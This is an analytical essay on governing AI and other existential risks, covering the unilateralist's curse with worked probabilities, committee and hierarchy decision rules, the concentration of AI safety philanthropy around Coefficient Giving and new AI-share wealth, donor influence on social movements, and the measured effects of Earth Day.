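The argument from power works only if people act on their opinions. A majority of Americans have agreed with the experts' warning for some time. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes an early survey in which 59 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26 per cent disagreed. But people who agree may not do anything about it. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes another early survey, in which 22 per cent of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years, while 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life.

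Politicians have more reason to back stricter rules for AI when supporters care enough to change their vote over them. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 60,000 want stricter rules. If one in a hundred of those supporters would change their vote over the issue, it is worth 600 votes. A company that opposed the rules could outweigh that by paying for advertisements about crime or taxes that moved 1,000 votes. If one in twenty of the same 60,000 supporters cared that much, the issue would be worth 3,000 votes, and those advertisements would no longer be enough.

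There are signs that AI has become more salient to the public since Seismic's survey of June 2025. In June 2026, RAi UK surveyed 2,055 British adults and found that people were becoming more cautious about AI. *UK Compass*, which is based on a 2026 survey of 2,774 British adults, claims that opinions about AI increasingly shape how people vote. However, people's stated reasons for voting are weak evidence, and candidates losing seats over AI would be more convincing.

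Campaigners can apparently make an issue more salient, at least briefly. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial in which 2,573 people each read a news article about a disruptive environmental protest and 649 did not. The issue became more salient to those who had just read an article. The trial does not establish whether this effect lasted a month, and protests about AI might have a different effect.

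The strongest public feelings about AI so far concern data centres. In a Gallup poll reported by ZNetwork, 71 per cent of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent of them strongly, while 53 per cent opposed having a nuclear power station. The argument from power requires feelings this strong. But a company that loses a planning dispute can build in another county and train the same model there, unless so many places refuse that it runs out of sites. Rules for the model itself would also need votes from legislators whose districts have no dispute over a data centre.

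## How the number of independent decision-makers changes the risk of error

Cremer and Kemp expect a large, varied group to make fewer mistakes than a small one, whereas Bostrom fears that if enough people can act independently, one of them will eventually make a fatal mistake. Both can be right, because the risk of error depends heavily on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision. Five scientists who vote on whether to publish a dangerous discovery will probably choose better than one scientist alone. But if any of the five can publish without the others' consent, the discovery is more likely to come out than if only one of them knew about it.

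### The unilateralist's curse

The story about Szilard's secret is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. In their model, several people consider the same project. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the project's value by a random amount.

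Suppose the true value is −1, so the project would do harm. Each judge's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge approves if the estimate is positive. A judge will approve this project only if they overestimate its value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

If any one of five judges can approve a harmful project alone, the project is stopped only if all five refuse. If each has an independent 84 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five do is 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so the project goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. With twenty judges, this rises to 97 per cent. More generally, if each of *N* judges has a probability *p* of wrongly approving, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. But if three of the five must agree, the project goes ahead only 3 per cent of the time,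 because at least three judges have to make the same mistake.

Now suppose the project is worth +1. A single judge wrongly refuses it 16 per cent of the time. If any one of five judges may act alone, the project is blocked only when all five refuse, which happens about 0.01 per cent of the time. If all five must agree, it is blocked 58 per cent of the time, because one refusal is enough.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Useful project fails |
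|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five may act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The curse is therefore a good argument for deciding jointly, but a weaker one for giving the decision to a single person, who makes each kind of mistake five times as often as a majority of five. A single authority can also recreate the curse by itself. If it reviews the same harmful project every year for five years, its errors are independent from year to year, and one approval is enough for the project to proceed, the chance of approval is again 58 per cent.

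Australia's rabbits are a real example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases are harder to judge. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published their findings. They accepted that publishing might help other countries build the bomb, but thought that ending the secrecy was worth the risk.

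The same problem occurs in reverse when anyone can block a project. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If they all judged resolutions honestly but with the errors in the example, then more often than not at least one of them would veto a resolution worth +1. Real vetoes also reflect national interests, which the model leaves out.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

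*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how hierarchies and polyarchies affect the mistakes an organisation makes. In a polyarchy, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and it goes ahead as soon as any unit approves it. In a hierarchy, each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved, and a project goes ahead only if the top level approves it too. With five judges, any one may act in a polyarchy, whereas all five must agree in a hierarchy.

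In a hierarchy in this sense, people at every level can reject a proposal, unlike under a ruler who decides alone. MIRI's treaty would create a small hierarchy of this kind, because both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve a large training run.

Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), adds committees that can require any number of approvals. Majority rule is best if good and bad projects are equally common, the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one, and judges are equally prone to accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. The committee should require more approvals if bad projects are more common or do more damage.

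In the example, a judge approves a good project 84 per cent of the time and a bad one 16 per cent of the time, so each approval multiplies the odds that the project is good by about 5.3, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. If good and bad projects are equally common, the odds that a project is good are 5.3 to 1 after three approvals and two refusals, about 149 to 1 after four approvals and one refusal, and about 4,200 to 1 after five approvals.

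A committee should go ahead only if these odds are greater than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If a bad project would do 100 times as much harm as a good one would do good, at least four of the five judges must approve. At 1,000 times, all five must approve. At 10,000 times, the committee should refuse even if all five approve. A project that might end civilisation could easily have a higher ratio, in which case it would need more judges, better evidence or a ban.

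Stricter rules also affect how long decisions take and how much work they require. In a five-level hierarchy, a bad project needs only 1.2 reviews on average, because first-level reviewers reject most bad projects, while a committee always needs five. But Sah and Stiglitz note that committee members can review a project at the same time, whereas a project in a hierarchy has to wait at every level. A hierarchy might need fewer reviews to screen risky experiments and still be a poor way to approve an urgent vaccine.

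An organisation's structure may also affect how good its decision-makers are. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. An organisation that can survive its bad periods might accept this variation for the sake of the good ones, but when the risk is existential, a single bad period could be enough to cause a catastrophe that can't be reversed.

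### When judges make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. People who studied under the same teachers, read the same papers or depend on the same donor will often make the same errors. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent.

Suppose that half of the variance in each judge's error comes from a source all five share. Each judge is as reliable as before, but a majority now approves the harmful project 11 per cent of the time, up from 3. All five approve it 1.5 per cent of the time, up from 0.01. Unanimous approval now multiplies the odds that a project is good by only about 40, down from 4,200. Even with a very large number of judges from the same background, a majority vote would still be wrong 8 per cent of the time.

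Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If any one of the five may act, the harmful project goes ahead 41 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when their errors are independent, because a group that thinks alike is less likely to include one rash member. If their errors were identical, the five would perform the same as a single judge under any rule. A field whose members think alike would therefore face less risk from one of them acting alone, but would also gain less from consulting them all.

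Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, says that when critics challenged research that makes flu viruses more transmissible, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. A reviewer from another field might know less about flu and still be more useful, as long as knowing less did not lead to much larger errors.

### Remedies and their limits

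Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act or block alone for the common good should become more reluctant to do so, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards either acting or blocking.

People can begin by sharing what they know. If the five judges averaged their independent estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to 0.45, and they would approve the harmful project only 1.3 per cent of the time. Averaging is better than voting, because voting gives a judge who barely approves the same weight as an enthusiastic one. But people who could each act alone may not know who the others are, and sometimes, as with Szilard's secret, telling them would be dangerous. They may still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

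People who cannot talk to each other can still adjust their judgement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains that your decision only matters if nobody else acts. If the other four judges have all considered the project and refused it, the odds are 149 to 1 that it is bad, even though you like it. Holding back is then the better choice. But the others can reason the same way. If everyone would hold back whatever they thought of the project, you learn nothing from their inaction and are left with your own favourable opinion. The post describes a solution in which people who like the project act only some of the time.

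Bostrom and colleagues also consider requiring a higher estimate before anyone acts. In a version where the values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four people who know this should each act only if their own estimate is above 1. A project worth −1 then goes ahead about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50. However, all four now refuse a project worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, which almost never happened before. A majority vote of five makes both errors less often, so a joint decision works better than individual caution.

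People can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would remove the curse, though that person would still have a 16 per cent chance of error. It would be more sensible to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or guess how such a vote would go. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused.

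National laws can shift the problem from actors within a country to countries themselves. If twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles and nineteen forbade it, the twentieth could still go ahead. An international vote would require a decision about who should take part. If only countries with the technology could vote, the vote would exclude those that never developed it because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as everyone else who would live with the results. A country might also vote intending to ignore the outcome if it lost.

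A more basic objection is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that following their principle would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were often too deferential, so the curse may have corrected another bias. The historical record also covers only mistakes that humanity survived, so it provides little evidence about fatal ones.

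Armstrong suggests that the curse is more serious, and the principle matters more, where nobody is likely to catch a mistake in time, as with rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI fell into all three groups. By contrast, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the years of testing that follow are designed to catch such problems. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless.

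### Efforts that add up in different ways

Even people who agree on what to do may not put in enough effort to do it. How much this matters depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared weakest-link and best-shot goods with those that depend on everyone's total effort. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on everyone's work together (total effort). If its height varies, attackers will climb over the lowest part (weakest link). If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters (best shot).

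Like the screening of DNA orders, keeping nuclear material away from terrorists is a weakest-link problem. If each of five stores independently has a 2 per cent chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent. With fifty stores, it is 64 per cent. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, where the errors are mistakes of judgement rather than lapses in security.

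In Varian's model, the participant with the least to gain relative to the cost determines how safe everybody is. Extra effort by the others would be wasted. But nobody can rely on the others' effort either, because anyone who does less lowers their own safety too. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people took advantage of others' contributions least in weakest-link cases and most in best-shot cases.

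A weakest-link risk therefore calls for a common minimum standard, money for participants who cannot afford to meet it, and some way to compel those who do not care. Varian also finds that making participants pay for a failure regardless of how careful they were does not generally produce the right level of effort against such a risk. Requiring payment only from those who fall below a set standard of care can produce it. Buterin's plan to hold people liable when an AI hacks into their equipment would probably need such a standard.

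Best-shot risks are different because one success can protect everybody. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the example of a missile system to divert an asteroid. Even a country that would benefit enough to justify paying for the whole system would prefer that another country paid. AI Impacts (2016) applies Barrett's categories to AI and classes the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence as a best-shot problem, like asteroid defence.

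Pooling money and researchers makes sense if everyone knows which approach will work, but several independent teams may be better if nobody does. If five independent teams each have a 20 per cent chance of success, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all share a wrong assumption, they will all fail. The choice depends on whether each team would still have a reasonable chance of success after the money is split, and on whether the teams would try different things.

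Greenhouse gas emissions add up, so the total matters more than any one country's share. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference, and an agreement could work without them. In Varian's model, adding identical participants does not increase total effort, which stays at what one would provide alone, even though the best total for the group rises with its size. An agreement among the largest contributors on how much each will do, with some penalty for those that do less than they agreed, suits such problems.

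Barrett also describes mutual restraint goods, which exist only if countries refrain from doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts puts a race to build superintelligence in this category. As with weakest-link goods, one country can spoil the result for everyone, but here it may also expect to benefit from doing so. Self-interest then adds to the risk from honest errors that the unilateralist's curse describes.

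No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which shows that a taboo can maintain restraint without a central authority. AI Impacts hopes that a similar taboo could develop around superintelligence. However, a country might train a dangerous AI system in secret, whereas everyone would know if it dropped a nuclear bomb. A taboo on training such systems would therefore need inspectors, at least until the systems became easy to detect.

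A single technology can involve more than one of these problems. One successful team may be enough to find a way to control superintelligence, but every developer that builds a superintelligence would then have to use the method. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it with every developer could spread the danger as well as the protection. A government could reasonably pay many independent teams to look for the method, have a varied panel decide whether it was safe to publish, and give one regulator the power to make every developer use it.

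## One dominant funder or many

Research teams looking for a way to control superintelligence are less independent if they all have to ask the same donor for money, because that donor's assumptions influence which teams exist. Much of the work on existential risk outside governments and companies depends on private donors, and one of them is much larger than the rest.

### How concentrated the money is

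Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff report that it began a programme on AI risk in 2016, quickly became the field's main grantmaker and had given $330 million by 2023. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be three times its total up to 2023. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million partway through 2026.

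The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking or giving money, estimates what the main funders of AI safety give:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
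| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from about 74 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The shares are rough because the bulletin's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own, some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and the list leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Coefficient's share of biosecurity funding is harder to estimate, because governments pay for much of the work on pandemics.

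Coefficient is still a dominant funder of AI safety. If it had left in 2025, the other funders in the table would have had to give almost four times as much as they did to replace its money. In 2026 they would have to give a little over twice as much, which is still a larger increase than most grantees could count on.

### The money expected from AI shares

Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In Asterisk's July 2026 conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. If they spent 10 per cent of that each year, it would be $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

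The political theorist Rob Reich replied that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At that rate, $400 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year in donations. Reich expects financial advisers to steer new donors towards donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger worries less about these funds, which he believes pay out around 20 per cent a year on average.

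Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders plan to donate 80 per cent of their shares, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values at $112 billion. Employees have also made pledges, which the company matches, and the company is putting 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic puts the combined total at roughly 20 per cent of its shares, or about $300 billion at the listing price, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

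Nobody knows how much of this money will go towards reducing existential risk. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives help for workers harmed by AI as its example, and the company says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of organisations like his, so Coefficient's share may keep falling without anyone planning it.

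More donors will not necessarily make funding more secure, because their fortunes could fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen, the founder of the funding platform Manifund, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the investor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If AI shares crashed, ten funders who all held them would have to cut their grants at about the same time. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, since money would be worth less to AI safety if AI itself slowed down.

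The source of the money may also influence what grantees are willing to ask for. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would presumably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares and of the pledges that depend on them. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient supports Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, while the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies going public. An investigator whose funding depends on those companies could feel some pressure even if no donor makes a threat.

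### What a large funder does well

One argument for concentration is that a dominant funder can employ more staff to assess grants. The *ai safety funder bulletin* counts 70 people working on AI safety at Coefficient, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. If its estimates for 2026 are right, Coefficient will give about $14 million per employee and the OpenAI Foundation $125 million. Two people probably could not examine $250 million of grants with the same care unless they relied heavily on outside advice.

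A large funder can also pay for things that a small one cannot. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. Eight donors with $20 million each could have funded it, but somebody would have had to persuade all eight. Coefficient also approved $10 million for an institute run by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the employee who investigated it. This saves time, but it also means that an error of judgement by two people can have very large consequences.

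Rich donors can also be patient because they can ignore public opinion, though this does not settle whether one such donor is better than five. Open Philanthropy paid for research on AI risk years before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable, and it did not have to convince voters or customers that the work was worthwhile. Berger makes a similar argument about malaria vaccines, whose main beneficiaries cannot vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Future generations are in the same position.

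Reich, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, gives a reason for donors to pool their money. He finds that wealthy Silicon Valley donors want to give very effectively, spend the money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. One way to achieve all three is to give to an organisation such as Coefficient, which already has the staff. Pooling also makes it less likely that two funders will unknowingly pay for the same work.

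The most disputed grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was $30 million to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff describe critics who say that it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say in how the company approached safety. Nobody can know what would have happened without the grant. In any case, a second large safety funder could not have blocked it, because extra funders can support projects that Coefficient wrongly rejects but cannot stop it from funding the wrong ones.

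### Why two might be better than one twice as large

In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors argued in detail for creating a second funder the size of Coefficient instead of doubling Coefficient itself. He acknowledges that he could benefit, because he advises donors for a living and runs a small global health fund that could receive some of the money.

His main worry is dependence. When most of a charity's income comes from one organisation, a single employee there can decide whether the charity survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. This is one person's experience, but charities have an obvious incentive to consider their main funder's views. If a group drops a plan before applying, there is no rejection on record.

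Charities cannot solve this problem simply by looking harder for other donors. If one funder supplies 56 per cent of a field's money, its grantees must get 56 per cent of their combined income from it. One charity can reduce its dependence only if another becomes more dependent, new money arrives, or the charity spends less. Most groups that get half their income from Coefficient would not want to halve their budgets to do without it.

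Small groups can replace a large funder more easily. When Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, stopped receiving money from Open Philanthropy, it raised more than $1.1 million from other donors in a month. Redwood Research would find this much harder, since Coefficient's staff recently recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years.

The adviser also expects several organisations to have fewer blind spots than one. A large funder's staff share a boss and a reputation to protect, even if the funder asks them to disagree with each other. He argues that excellent staff also have limited time and will sometimes be wrong, and that when one funder is dominant, nobody else has enough money to correct its mistakes.

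Grants also vary widely in size, and one organisation is unlikely to be good at making all of them. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, for a total of $6 million. Coefficient's public records list 226 AI safety grants, averaging nearly $2 million. A researcher who needs $20,000 for three months of work should not have to wait behind a new institute asking for $100 million. Checking both applications in the same way would mean spending too much time on the small one or taking too little care over the large one.

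A dominant funder also influences which ideas people consider. Campos and Schiff describe how Open Philanthropy's strategic views spread through the courses, fellowships, conferences and new organisations it funded. Many of the people who now judge its grants, or apply for them, learned about the subject in programmes it paid for, so their agreement with its views is weaker evidence for those views than it appears.

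The adviser admits that a second Coefficient would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them away from the old one, and it would probably make worse grants at first. If it recruited from the same circle, it might also share the same opinions. He suggests hiring from outside effective altruism, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. They would bring different experience, though few of them will have assessed AI research.

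The objection he takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. He answers that there will probably be fewer than fifteen funders of this size, and that they can consult each other. This would help, but funders who talk before making up their minds may talk each other into the same mistake. They could reduce this risk by writing down their own judgements before comparing them.

Another of his arguments has held up less well. He doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year, and concluded that the new money would sit unspent if donors gave it all to the existing organisations. But GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, expects to grow from $418 million of grants in 2025 to around $1 billion in 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Coefficient's AI safety grants are growing even faster. It is too early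 to tell whether the extra money is doing as much good per dollar.

### What happened when large funders left

For most of 2022 the field did have a second large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February, and its staff hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September they had committed about $160 million. In November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned together and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

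Some grantees had made plans that depended on money they never received. Others had received their money but then faced claims from the bankrupt company's creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their funding, but it also raised its standards for new grants because less money was available.

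This episode supports arguments on both sides. The newcomer was a fraudster's fund, which is an argument for established institutions that check where their money comes from. But the damage would have been far worse if FTX had been the only large funder, and some grantees survived because another remained. The Future Fund had also given more than a hundred people budgets to distribute as they saw fit. They could correct one another's judgement, but they all lost their budgets in the same week.

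The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private donor to nuclear security when it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. An outside evaluation had found that its strategy was unlikely to reach its goal. Rough estimates put private funding for the field at $50 million a year before it left and $30 million afterwards. MacArthur gave notice and made a last round of grants, so its grantees had time to prepare. But other donors replaced only part of the money, even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 made nuclear war a much more pressing worry.

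MacArthur may have been right that its strategy was failing, but its decision to leave shrank the whole field, including groups that were trying other strategies. Two foundations half its size might have read the same evaluation differently, and one might have stayed. Both might also have left, in which case having two funders would have made no difference.

Pooled funders can lose donors too. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of starting a rival foundation. Many people admired him for putting results before vanity. He later left the foundation out of his estate plans, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year donations for the first time.

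### Do donors change what movements want?

A dominant funder could make a movement more cautious by choosing groups that were already moderate or by making the groups it funds more moderate. Critics of donors often have the second in mind, but much of the evidence fits the first.

Jenkins and Eckert (1986), in *Channeling Black Insurgency*, traced foundation grants to the American civil rights movement from the 1950s to 1980. Foundations mostly responded to protest already under way. They then favoured moderate organisations with professional staff, such as the legal defence fund that had grown out of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and gave little to more militant groups. The donors were mainly choosing moderates, but such choices can change a movement even if nobody in it changes their mind, because the groups with money hire staff and keep going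 while the others shrink.

In the early twentieth century, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. It was short of money, and one of its donors, a left-wing foundation called the Garland Fund, was more interested in other issues. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) uses letters between the two organisations to argue that the fund helped to move the NAACP towards legal cases about segregated schools. She calls this "movement capture".

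Money was probably not the only reason the NAACP turned to the courts. A Senate filibuster had stopped an anti-lynching bill in 1922, which gave the group grounds to try litigation, and it kept campaigning against lynching in the 1930s. The new direction was also not obviously more moderate, since it led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, one of the movement's greatest victories. A donor can therefore redirect a group without making it timid, and the change may help some of its members' aims and harm others.

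Bartley (2007), in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements*, describes a third kind of influence. In the 1990s, foundations wanted a system for certifying wood from well-managed forests. They paid for the certifying bodies and for environmental groups that protested against shops selling uncertified wood. The protests gave companies a reason to join the scheme, so the protesters did not have to become moderate. By funding both, the foundations steered confrontational groups towards a market solution that many of the groups had not set out to create.

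In AI too, donors may influence public demands by choosing which groups to fund or by putting pressure on groups they already fund. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for years, but this did not permanently moderate MIRI, which now demands a halt to advanced AI development. This is weak evidence, because MIRI is only one group and had strong views before it had large donors. A better test would compare the public demands of applicants that narrowly won a large grant with those of similar applicants that narrowly missed it, over the next few years. If the demands did not diverge, critics should worry more about which groups donors select and less about pressure on those they already fund.

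### Ways of spreading the decisions

Donors who want more variety can divide the decisions, the money or both. Regranting divides only the decisions, by giving several people budgets and letting each decide alone what to support. Manifund works this way, and its regrantors can act within days on work they know well. Regranting is cheap to set up and good for small grants. However, the donor still controls the money and can end the whole scheme, and regrantors who hope for another budget next year have some reason to please the donor.

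The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to assess the same applications separately before its donor decides. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, uses the same process and plans four funding rounds a year. Its first money came from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, so it adds new judges but not a wholly new source of money.

A donor lottery helps people who give too little to justify much research. Suppose a hundred people each put $10,000 into a pool and draw one name at random. The winner decides where the whole $1 million goes. On average each person still directs $10,000, but only the winner has to spend weeks studying the options, and $1 million is enough to justify that effort. Lotteries also bring in new decision-makers, since any entrant might win. They do little to offset a dominant funder's influence, because it would take a thousand such pools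 to match what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

Only several large funders of comparable size would divide both the judgement and the money. Even then, they could choose to act together, as American climate foundations did when they adopted a joint plan. Reich's democratic objection would also remain, because he regards large-scale giving as the use of private wealth to gain public influence and thinks it therefore needs public scrutiny. Several funders might check one another's mistakes without being any more accountable to the public than a single funder.

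The Anthropic listing makes other large funders possible for the first time since FTX collapsed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts each co-founder's wealth at more than $20 billion. A co-founder who set aside 80 per cent of that and spent a tenth of it each year would give $1.6 billion annually, more than Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Spending 1.5 per cent a year, which Reich considers typical, would mean giving $240 million, about what the OpenAI Foundation is expected to give to AI safety in 2026. But the co-founders helped to build the same company and hold its shares. To counterbalance one another, they would have to hire people who disagree with them and sell much of their stock before they need the money.

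## What moved environmental policy: mass protest, insider bargains and foundation plans

Besides the joint plan that American climate foundations adopted, environmentalists have tried mass protests, private bargaining with companies and campaigns against individual power stations. Their record is longer than that of any campaign about existential risk, and researchers have measured parts of it.

### Earth Day and the laws that followed

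In 1969 Gaylord Nelson, a US senator from Wisconsin, proposed a national day of teaching about the environment, hoping to force the subject into politics. On 22 April 1970 between 20 and 25 million people, about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. Congress passed the Clean Air Act later that year, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973.

Nelson's idea for Earth Day came from the top, but its organisation was decentralised. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, describe a central committee that sent out materials on request and left communities to plan their own events. The large environmental groups did little to promote the day. About 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools took part, with lectures, marches, tree planting and litter collection.

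Historians widely credit Earth Day with helping to bring about the new environmental laws, but the order of events does not prove that it did. President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970, almost four months before Earth Day. Rising public concern could have produced both the protests and the laws.

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in Albion, Michigan. Students there cleaned up a stretch of river, which became a park, and the city later opened a recycling centre. Walt Pomeroy, the student who led the clean-up, later created a confederation of more than a hundred student environmental groups. But the city had asked for the clean-up because it already wanted a park, and Pomeroy might have become a campaigner anyway.

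### What the rain revealed

Hungerman and Moorthy get around this problem by using the weather. Rain presumably spoiled some Earth Day events, but it should not have fallen more heavily on towns that cared less about the environment. If rainy places later turned out differently from dry ones, Earth Day is a likely reason. In simplified form, they estimate

*y* = *α* + *φr* + controls,

where *y* is an outcome in a community years later and *r* is the rain on 22 April 1970 minus the usual rain for that date. The number of interest is *φ*, the change in the outcome for each extra unit of rain. The controls cover region, year and the community's characteristics in the 1970 census.

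They looked at three main outcomes:

| Outcome | Years | Effect of one standard deviation more rain |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to environmental spending, among people under 20 in 1970 | 1977–1993 | 0.08 standard deviations higher |
| Carbon monoxide in the air | 1970–1988 | 0.086 standard deviations higher |
| Share of births with a congenital abnormality | 1980–1988 | 0.13 standard deviations higher |

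These effects are modest but not trivial. Each extra millimetre of rain made people less favourable to environmental spending by about as much as being a year older did, and a standard deviation of rain is about 4 millimetres. The carbon monoxide effect equals about one twenty-fifth of the average fall in that pollutant over the period. Hungerman and Moorthy found no effect on pollutants such as ozone, which wind can carry hundreds of miles, so local habits do little to change their levels.

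The effect on carbon monoxide became statistically significant only about five years after Earth Day. One possible reason is that the schoolchildren of 1970 had to start driving before their habits could affect the air. Hungerman and Moorthy check whether this is plausible. By 1975 about a quarter of drivers had been under 20 on Earth Day, and one standard deviation of rain that day changed the average level of carbon monoxide by 8 per cent. If only the younger drivers changed, and *e* is their pollution as a fraction of what it would have been, then 0.75 + 0.25*e* = 0.92, so *e* is 0.68, meaning they would have had to pollute about 30 per cent less. New technology cut emissions from the average car by more than that between 1970 and 1975, but it is a large effect to attribute to somewhat better weather on one school day.

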